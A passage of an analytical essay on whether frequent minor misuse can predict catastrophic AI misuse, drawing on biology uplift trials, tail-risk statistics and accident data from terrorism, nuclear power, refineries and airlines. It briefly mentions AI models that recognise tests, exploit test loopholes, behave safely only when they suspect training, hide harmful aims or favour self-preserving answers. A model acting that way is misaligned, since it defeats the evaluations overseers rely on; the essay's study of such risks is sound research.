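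If a single decision could cost $1 trillion, the limit after a million decisions would be $100 quadrillion, which is too high to guarantee anything. Christiano says the formula is meaningful only when ρ × k, the damage that systems can do before anyone retrains them, is small compared with everything at stake. In high-stakes settings, one failure can outweigh all earlier experience. He leaves these settings to a second half of the alignment problem, "handling catastrophes", which he did not yet know how to define precisely.

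Prevalence is an average, which is a suitable measure when each error does little harm. A nudity classifier that improves a little every month is good enough, even if it makes thousands of mistakes along the way. The same reasoning fails for a harm so severe that good average performance cannot make up for it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that training a system to do well on average, as developers usually do, may do little to control rare behaviour that causes great harm. If a system behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a training run with ten million inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an input.

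A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could ruin even that world if people couldn't understand what each piece was for. His definition of low-stakes also excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people, both of which worry people who study misalignment.

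Developers can sometimes bring a high-stakes setting closer to a low-stakes one. If an AI system can only propose changes to a company's software, and a person approves them and can reverse them, it has fewer ways to do irreparable damage than if it made the changes directly. This helps less with misuse, since a developer can't take back an answer about pathogens after someone has read it.

### Learning by releasing

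OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", releasing systems in steps and using what it learns from each release to improve the next. No laboratory can foresee everything that millions of people will try. A company that kept its models private until it had perfect safeguards might release a far more powerful system without ever having seen how the public uses its models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If tests miss more, companies have more reason to learn from watching real use. OpenAI's changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress show that this can work for harms that occur many times a week.

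Learning from errors can prevent catastrophes only if smaller failures come first and someone notices them. This assumption underlies the prediction, in the commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework, that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse. If it holds, releasing weaker models early is a good way to collect warnings, but if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, early release only makes it happen sooner. Warnings also come too late for a model whose weights are already public, because the company can no longer withdraw it.

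Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. If safeguards are too strict, the mistake is at least easy to discover. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5, it could count the ordinary requests it was turning away, but it had no comparable figure for the attacks it had prevented.

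This creates a bias even in a careful company. Excessive caution produces complaints every day, but insufficient caution may have no visible effect for years and then lead to a disaster. A team that responds only to errors it can see will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards. Each step may be reasonable, as Anthropic's later loosening of the Fable 5 classifier seems to have been, but Anthropic had to check that change with test cases because real use could not show whether it was justified.

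### Errors made on purpose

Red-teaming produces errors on demand. When a tester gets past a safeguard, the company can see the failure immediately, trace its cause and fix it without anyone being harmed, and the tester can do it again the next day. Red-teaming meets every condition of the loop except perhaps the last, that future errors resemble past ones.

Real users may try something no tester considered, which is also a limit of planted test messages. The Alignment Research Center adds that attackers may spend more effort than the testers did, and that an intelligent system might avoid catastrophic behaviour whenever it suspects it is in training. A company may therefore fix every failure its testers find and still miss the most important ones.

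The Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an example of it. In its simplest illustration, a catastrophe occurs only when 20 features inside the network are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too rare to find by sampling. Real features may well depend on one another, and an analyst who assumed independence could badly underestimate the risk, as could one who assumed that safeguards fail independently.

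The method also needs a program that can recognise a catastrophic action, which the Center does not yet know how to build. In its experiments so far, the new methods have not beaten importance sampling, an older technique similar to the weighted sampling that Meta uses to measure prevalence.

Uplift trials address a different gap by measuring how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. One group gets a model and another gets only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

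Anthropic calls these trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker needs materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a plan. In 2024 it had run a small laboratory experiment with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The experiment found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well.

### The trial with 153 novices

Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and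 the models had no safety classifiers. The researchers judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, that interval is compatible with a rate with AI from about 1.6 to 17 per cent.

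Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of participants to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer did, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI gives novices no help, but it does count against the idea that these models made the work easy, since nearly 95 per cent of the people who had them failed.

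The partial results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned comparison, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

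The effect was much larger on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted difficult biology problems without a laboratory, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference may mean that the models had the knowledge but novices lacked the practical skill to use it in a laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the researchers on the laboratory trial, gave another explanation in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

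In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill was holding the others back.

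Many of the 56, however, had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, so practical skill may have been much less of an obstacle than it had seemed. But the rate could be higher partly because people careful enough to choose correctly were also better at lab work.

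Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. Even a precise result would describe the average novice, whereas the danger comes from the few who are unusually able or persistent. Only nine people in the original trial completed the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

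The trial was also slow compared with the technology it measured. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight weeks were over. The results appeared six months after the last session, and the explanation for them followed nearly nine months later. If a spam team learned of its mistakes on that schedule, it would already have replaced the classifiers that made them.

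## Whether frequent cases reveal how bad the worst could be

The novice trial took more than a year to run and explain, but moderation teams already have records of many thousands of less serious cases. The first reply to the argument is that a company could use those records to estimate how often a catastrophe would occur, if minor and catastrophic misuse follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Seismologists and insurers use related methods to estimate the probability of rare earthquakes and other natural disasters.

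To estimate the risk of extreme cases from frequent ones, a team needs a severity for every case of misuse, such as the number of people it harms. With enough small cases, the team could then work out the shape of the distribution of severities and calculate the probability of a case far worse than any it has seen.

### Severe cases and busy offenders

People in trust and safety also call abuse heavy-tailed when a few actors cause most of it. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 abusive accounts send 80 per cent of its scam messages. Banning those 100 would stop more scams than banning 5,000 of the abusive accounts at random, so the company has good reason to investigate the most active abusive accounts.

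How active people are doesn't show how much harm a single case can do. The busiest scammer may never do worse than empty someone's bank account, while someone else may get decisive help with a pathogen in only ten messages.

### Estimating the tail exponent

The usual model for the severity of large events is the power law,

P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−a),

where X is the severity of a case, x₀ is the threshold above which the formula holds, and a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1.5, one case in 1,000 is more than 100 times as severe as the threshold, and one in a million is more than 10,000 times as severe. Those one-in-a-million cases would still account for 1 per cent of the total harm.

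Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give a formula for estimating the exponent from n cases above the threshold:

a = n / [ln(x₁/x₀) + ln(x₂/x₀) + … + ln(xₙ/x₀)].

The standard error is about a/√n. (Their own exponent is one higher than a, because they apply it to the probability density.)

Suppose a company has 100 such cases and estimates a at 1.5. The standard error is 0.15, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. The chance that a case is more than 10,000 times as severe as the threshold could then be from one in 65,000 to one in 15 million, a range of more than 200-fold. With about 6,000 cases, the range would shrink to a factor of two. The company can therefore learn a lot about large cases from many small ones, provided that the same curve describes both.

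The cases also have to be independent, which is doubtful if a few people cause most of the abuse. If only ten people were behind the 100 cases, and each person's cases were about equally harmful, the company would effectively have ten data points. The interval for *a* would then run from about 0.6 to 2.4, which is too wide to be useful.

The formula also produces an exponent whether or not the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow one and ruled it out for some. The choice of curve matters most far from the data. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which discusses how to quantify risks from advanced AI, uses an exponential distribution as a simple example of how losses might vary. On that curve, a loss 10,000 times the average would practically never happen.

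### An attack as deadly as September 11

Terrorism is a good test of the method because its long record contains many small attacks and one enormous one. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one would kill as many people as the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 according to the database. They removed that attack before fitting any curve, so the largest one left was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

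The death tolls of attacks that killed at least ten people fitted a power law with a ≈ 1.4. On that curve, such an attack has about a one-in-2,600 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. To allow for luck in the historical record, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, fitted a curve to each and averaged the results. They repeated this with other types of curve.

| Curve for the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
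|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not show which curve was right, so Clauset and Woodard put the probability at 11 to 35 per cent. Those are the best estimates, and the intervals around them stretch from 6 to 67 per cent. Still, an attack of this size was clearly a serious possibility, and an analyst could have known this beforehand, because data ending in 1998 gave a similar estimate.

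Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021 if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400. If small and large events follow the same curve, and that curve doesn't change, a fall in the number of small events is good evidence that the risk of a large one has fallen too.

An AI company would have to extrapolate much further than the terrorism estimate does. The New York attack killed about five and a half times as many people as the one in Sinjar. Even if a company counted the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight deaths, as its worst case of misuse, OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths would be more than 100 times as high. The choice of curve changes the terrorism estimate threefold, and power-law and log-normal estimates differ more the further they extrapolate.

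Mixing different kinds of event can also hide the dangerous ones. International attacks, in which the attacker and target came from different countries, made up 12 per cent of the database and had a much heavier tail (a was about 0.93). A curve fitted to these attacks alone gave a 48 per cent chance that they would include one as large as the attack in New York. The estimate for all attacks together was lower, which is impossible because the full set includes the international ones, so at least one of the curves must be wrong. A company that fitted one curve to all its misuse cases would mostly be describing the most common kind, such as fraud.

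The journal published replies under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, including those by Gill (2013), White (2013) and Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013). Gill doubted that 40 years of attacks came from one unchanging distribution, because home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe and grown elsewhere. White used assassinations of American presidents to show how history can mislead. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five in the 20th century, but there was one.

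Cui and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In four of six set-ups, the 90 per cent intervals contained it roughly as often as they should. In the other two, they contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. The real uncertainty about a large attack may therefore be greater than the table suggests.

### Forecasting a model's rare outputs

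Developers can get around the shortage of real cases by applying similar mathematics to a model's outputs, which they can generate in large numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

A model can refuse the same query 9,999 times and give a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Even when the model refuses, p shows testers whether the refusal was nearly certain or lucky.

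To make a forecast, they measure p for every test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores. They then extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst query is likely to be in a larger set.

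For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, the exponent, ignoring its minus sign, shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It falls from 6 for 100 queries to 4 for 1,000, about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

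Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 queries about how to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all the settings they tried, this fell to 72 per cent, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler log-normal method.

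Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. A smaller test sampled many complete answers and searched them for key information. Its average error was only about a factor of 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not predict what the model would do in practice.

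The forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a popular service handles billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but lacked the resources to check. They also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Forecasts of misalignment also require the model to behave after release as it did in testing, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

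These forecasts predict how often a model gives a dangerous answer, not how much harm follows, so they can help a company estimate only the chance that an attempt gets past its safeguards.

### Similar scores, different tails

Two models can look equally safe on an ordinary test and still differ in their rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully, and Phi-4 1.0 per cent. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests, Qwen to 64 per cent and Phi-4 to 27 per cent. The size of these differences would have been hard to predict from the single-answer results.

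Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make the model less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. This produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automated judge of what is harmful. A developer has the weights but may not have such a judge.

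The language model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and one version raised the chance to 19 per cent. Test queries can therefore give a very poor estimate of the risk even when they mean nearly the same thing as real ones.

A large enough set of wordings may solve part of this problem. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their reworded queries to reliably predict the worst results among the other 70 per cent. But the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the same model wrote both.

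Importance sampling still needs the altered model to produce some failures, but the Alignment Research Center hopes to develop methods that don't. One of them represents the activity in each layer of a network as a bell-shaped distribution and calculates how that distribution changes from layer to layer to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If this worked, it might expose a system that hides harmful aims, because even a very careful one would probably have a small chance of slipping up.

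The Center also identifies a problem with any attempt to learn about catastrophes from typical behaviour. A feature inside the network that represents lethality might be very informative about catastrophic actions but almost useless for describing ordinary ones, so a method designed to describe ordinary behaviour well would probably leave it out.

### When the worst events have another cause

Extrapolation fails if the largest events arise in a different way from the rest. Sornette (2009) calls such events dragon-kings in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. *Dragon-kings* (2012) explains that the "king" comes from countries where most people's wealth follows a power law but the royal family is many times richer than the curve predicts.

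*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that most radiation releases from nuclear accidents fitted a power law, but the four largest (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) were well above it and close to one another in size. One possible reason is that an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point, as each failure causes others. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis included only 15 releases.

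The cost of nuclear accidents is more directly relevant to moderation metrics. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island in 1979. But the tail became much heavier, with a tail exponent of about 0.55, and Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the database. A regulator who tracked only the median cost would have seen an improvement. Some of the fall may have come from better reporting of small accidents, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, but the median would have been just as misleading.

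Someone who runs investment scams and a group that wants to start a pandemic have different aims and need different skills and materials, so records of scams may not indicate whether such a group exists. But the New York attack was more than five times as deadly as any other in the database and still fitted the curve for smaller attacks, so we can't assume that an unusually large event has a separate cause. A company would have to check whether it does for each kind of harm.

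### When attackers or models change

Attackers who plan worse harm may hide more carefully, which makes the tail look lighter than it is. Suppose the true exponent is 1.2, but a company's chance of detecting a case halves with each tenfold rise in severity. The company will then estimate the exponent at 1.5, and its estimate of the chance of a case at least 10,000 times as severe as the threshold will be one-sixteenth of the true value. More data would not correct the error, because the extra cases would have the same bias.

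Safeguards also distort the record. Gill objected that terrorism databases mostly leave out attacks the authorities thwarted, and Clauset and Woodard accept that their estimates hold only if prevention stays at its past level. If an AI company blocks most requests about weapons but lets many scams through, its record of completed harm will reflect those choices. A published jailbreak that worked on the weapons safeguards could quickly change the curve.

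More capable models could also change how often severe harm occurs relative to minor harm. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses mathematically how small random changes can push a system past a critical threshold and produce heavy-tailed damage. The result is theoretical and does not show that current AI systems behave this way, but it gives a reason to worry that data from models below such a threshold could understate the damage possible above it.

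A change in the tail might hardly affect typical cases. If a new model lowered the tail exponent *a* from 1.8 to 1.2, the median case above the threshold would become only about 20 per cent more severe, while cases at least 10,000 times as severe as the threshold would become 250 times as likely. A company would have a good chance of noticing the change if it had 100 cases from before and 100 from after, but probably not if it had ten of each.

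Insurers have the same problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that models based on past losses will lag behind AI agents, because the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. They think the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as models become more accurate, and they contrast refund policies that a chatbot invented in 2022 with wrongful-death suits in 2025. A few well-known cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the lead author works for an AI insurance company. But these cases illustrate how accuracy can improve while the possible harm grows.

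Trout and colleagues also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for many customers at once. Records of separate small failures would not show how large such a shared failure could be.

### What a company would have to record

To fit a curve, a company needs the severity of each case as a number. Neither prevalence, which uses views as a stand-in for harm, nor a count of bans provides this. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public database, rates the severity of about 1,500 incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical and financial, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). But the paper treats the ratings as ordinal, so a higher rating is worse by an unknown amount. Nobody can estimate a tail exponent from them without deciding how many times worse each level is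 than the one below.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale with numerical thresholds. The top level covers anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Such thresholds make a scale much more useful, but a top level with no upper limit puts a million deaths in the same category as a billion. The official scale for nuclear accidents has the same problem because it stops at 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 for the scale to match the damage.

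An AI company would do better to record estimated deaths, injuries and financial losses for every case above a fixed threshold, with a range where it is unsure. For cases it stopped early, it should estimate the harm they could have caused and record that figure separately from actual harm, because it depends on judgement. It should also separate fraud, hacking and biological misuse, and link cases that involve the same people so that one group with 50 cases doesn't count as 50 independent examples.

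To notice when the curve moves, the company would need to record which model and safeguards were in use. It would also need to estimate how many cases it missed at each level of severity, partly by using planted tests and outside tips. To make the forecasts that Jones and colleagues describe, it would need to measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of real queries and repeat the measurement for each new model. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small trial release, then monitoring the highest probabilities after full release.

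One company may have too few severe cases to estimate how bad the worst could be. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public incidents with insurers' private records, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Shared records would also help catch people who move from one company's model to another.

A company could test the method as Clauset and Woodard did, by removing its largest fraud or hacking cases, fitting a curve to the rest, and checking whether the curve gave the removed cases a reasonable probability. If it did not, the company would have a strong reason not to extrapolate to anything worse. Passing the test would support forecasts for the same kind of misuse, at severities not far beyond those in the data. It would not justify using fraud cases to forecast a biological attack, for which the company may have no completed cases.

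## When small accidents predict large ones in other industries

A company with no completed attacks to study might still learn from events that stopped short of one. Factories, airlines and nuclear plants have tried to learn about disasters from smaller events for almost a century. Some of the events they counted had almost nothing to do with the disasters they feared, while others were clear warnings that people failed to use.

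### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, used insurance records to argue that there are many trivial accidents for every serious one. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* recounts his best-known ratio, in which one of every 330 accidents causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

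Hollnagel (2015) treats the fixed ratio as a myth and dates its first version to 1929. He also describes a later, much larger analysis by Frank Bird of 1,753,498 accidents in 21 groups of industries. For each major injury, Bird found ten minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 with no loss. He thought it foolish to put all one's effort into the few serious events when the 630 accidents with property damage or no loss gave a much larger basis for controlling accidents.

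The ratio of minor to serious accidents doesn't imply that cutting the minor ones will cut the serious ones in proportion, though many managers concluded that it did. Suppose a factory has 1,000 minor injuries a year, 990 from slips and cuts and ten from electric shocks, and one worker a year dies of electrocution. If better floors and gloves halved the slips and cuts, minor injuries would fall by almost half, to 505, but electrocution would still kill one worker a year.

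Heinrich's claim was narrower than the slogan that came from it. As Hollnagel observes, the 1929 text implies that the three kinds of outcome happen in the same way. Someone who trips on the same loose step 330 times may well break a leg once, but the same reasoning may not hold for a count that mixes accidents on loose steps with accidents involving exposed wiring.

### What an injury rate can predict

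American companies have measured safety for about 50 years by the total recordable incident rate. An injury is recordable if, for example, it requires treatment beyond first aid or keeps someone off work. The rate is

recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked,

and since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, it gives roughly the percentage of workers hurt in a year. Companies use it to choose contractors and judge managers, and it may affect their insurance premiums.

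*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. It found that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in TRIR was random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. The paper also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, and concluded that the two follow different patterns and have different causes.

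The paper reports a data set of 3.26 trillion hours. That would take about 109 million people working full-time for 15 years, so the true figure is probably in the billions. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the main statistical point, which anyone can check by hand. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and a company with 24 in six million hours has a rate of 0.8. These records don't show which company is safer, even though the first rate is almost twice the second, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap so much. The first runs from 0.69 to 2.95 and the second from 0.54 to 1.19.

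This part of the result does not carry over to moderation. A yearly count of five injuries could easily have been three or eight by chance, but chance barely changes a moderation count in the millions.

The more relevant finding is that injury rates were not associated with deaths, though the noise weakens it. If the injury rate is almost entirely luck, it could hardly track deaths even if the two had the same causes, and deaths are rare enough to be noisy themselves. The missing association therefore doesn't show that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, as Hallowell and colleagues infer. Their data do support their practical advice that a company shouldn't take a falling injury rate as a sign that fewer people will die.

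### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

BP then set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had significantly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion and had "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Personal safety covers falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. Handrails and hard hats improve personal safety but don't stop a tower from overflowing.

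The case fits the factory example closely, but it is only one case, and people know about it because the refinery exploded. It doesn't show how many refineries had equally good injury rates and never had a disaster. The panel also did not investigate the explosion itself, as Process Engineering's *BP to act on damning Texas City report* points out, so its finding is about how BP's managers read their figures, not what caused the accident. The case is still valuable to the argument about moderation because it documents the false confidence that critics fear, in a company whose managers had strong reasons to want to know the truth.

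Flammable vapour had escaped from the same stack several times in the previous decade without exploding. These releases were better warnings, but they did not affect the injury rate because nobody was hurt. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a long period without a process accident does not show that all is well, and may make people complacent while safeguards deteriorate.

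### Airlines with more incidents did not have more deaths

Airlines keep good records of both small events and crashes, so researchers can compare the two directly. The statisticians Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang did this for major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the danger to passengers as the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. An accident counts as 1 if it kills everyone on board and 0.2 if it kills a fifth of the passengers.

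All the correlations between how many small events an airline had and its death risk were slightly negative. If small events predicted large ones, the correlations should have been positive.

| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

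In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) repeated the comparison by year instead of by airline. From 1987 to 2006, the yearly rate of all accidents had a correlation of −0.18 with death risk when measured per departure and −0.13 when measured per hour flown.

We cannot conclude that minor accidents protect passengers. The large American airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996, and Barnett and Wang could not rule out that all the airlines were equally safe. USAir's death risk was about five times that of its competitors in that decade and about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, no measure could have predicted which would have more deaths.

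The yearly figures have the same weakness. With 20 data points, a correlation usually has to be stronger than about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant. Even the rate of fatal accidents per departure, which counts every accident that contributes to the death risk, has a correlation with that risk of only 0.41. Since even such a closely related measure falls short, the test is too weak to show much about minor accidents.

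Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on domestic American jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the people on board fell by a factor of eight. Anyone judging the danger by the total number of accidents would have thought flying was becoming much more dangerous.

Neither paper advises airlines to ignore small events. Barnett and Wang write that safety staff must learn whatever they can from each one, and object only to using the total to measure an airline's safety. Similarly, a moderation team's investigators may learn something about catastrophic misuse from reading one conversation closely, even if they can't learn it from the monthly count of such conversations.

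### Small accidents of the same kind

The best evidence for the triangle comes from mines. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 sites, whereas the other studies covered ten companies or a handful of airlines. Whether the triangle appeared depended on how the researchers defined severity. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the American government institute behind the work explains that the triangle appeared when they measured severity by working days lost, with a weaker effect at each step down in severity. It did not appear when they used the mine safety regulator's official categories.

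A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), reports that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. This finding has more than one possible explanation. A falling rock that causes a minor injury might have killed someone if it had landed a metre away. Or a mine with careless managers may have more accidents of every kind, in which case its sprained ankles would predict deaths even if their causes have nothing to do with how people die. Fixing the causes of minor injuries would save lives under the first explanation, but not necessarily under the second. The institute lists the search for common causes as future work.

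Sorting accidents by hazard helps to separate the two explanations. The Dutch government keeps an unusually detailed database for this purpose, called Storybuilder. It holds more than 30,000 workplace accidents from 1998 to 2014 and 330 major leaks of hazardous material (Bellamy, 2018). For each accident, analysts trace the sequence of events and record which barriers failed, such as a guard rail or a pressure alarm, and what human or organisational failing lay behind it. In a 2015 analysis of the workplace accidents, Bellamy concluded that small accidents do reveal the causes of larger ones, but only within the same type of hazard. Minor falls from ladders, for example, can help explain fatal falls from ladders but not gas leaks.

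NQA, a certification company, similarly reports that the ratio of minor to major accidents can be consistent within one type, such as being hit by a vehicle at work, but varies enormously between types. That is why no single ratio holds for a whole company. If one hazard kills one victim in 20 and another kills one in 20,000, the overall ratio mainly reflects how common each hazard is at the company.

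The safety researcher Hale had reached a similar view in 2000 in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*. He called the belief that major and minor accidents share their causes "only partly true", and warned that it can mislead companies that hope to prevent disasters by studying minor accidents. According to Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle*, Hale proposed instead identifying the scenarios that could end in major harm and concentrating on the incidents that belong to them.

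In NQA's example of judging an accident by the harm it could have caused, scaffolding collapses overnight and hurts nobody. If it fell in a storm that would have stopped work anyway, the collapse may not need much of a response. If it could just as easily have fallen at midday with people on it, only the time of day prevented deaths. An accident log that recorded only injuries and damage would have the same entry for both collapses.

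### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident sequence precursor programme has estimated how close actual events at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor's core.

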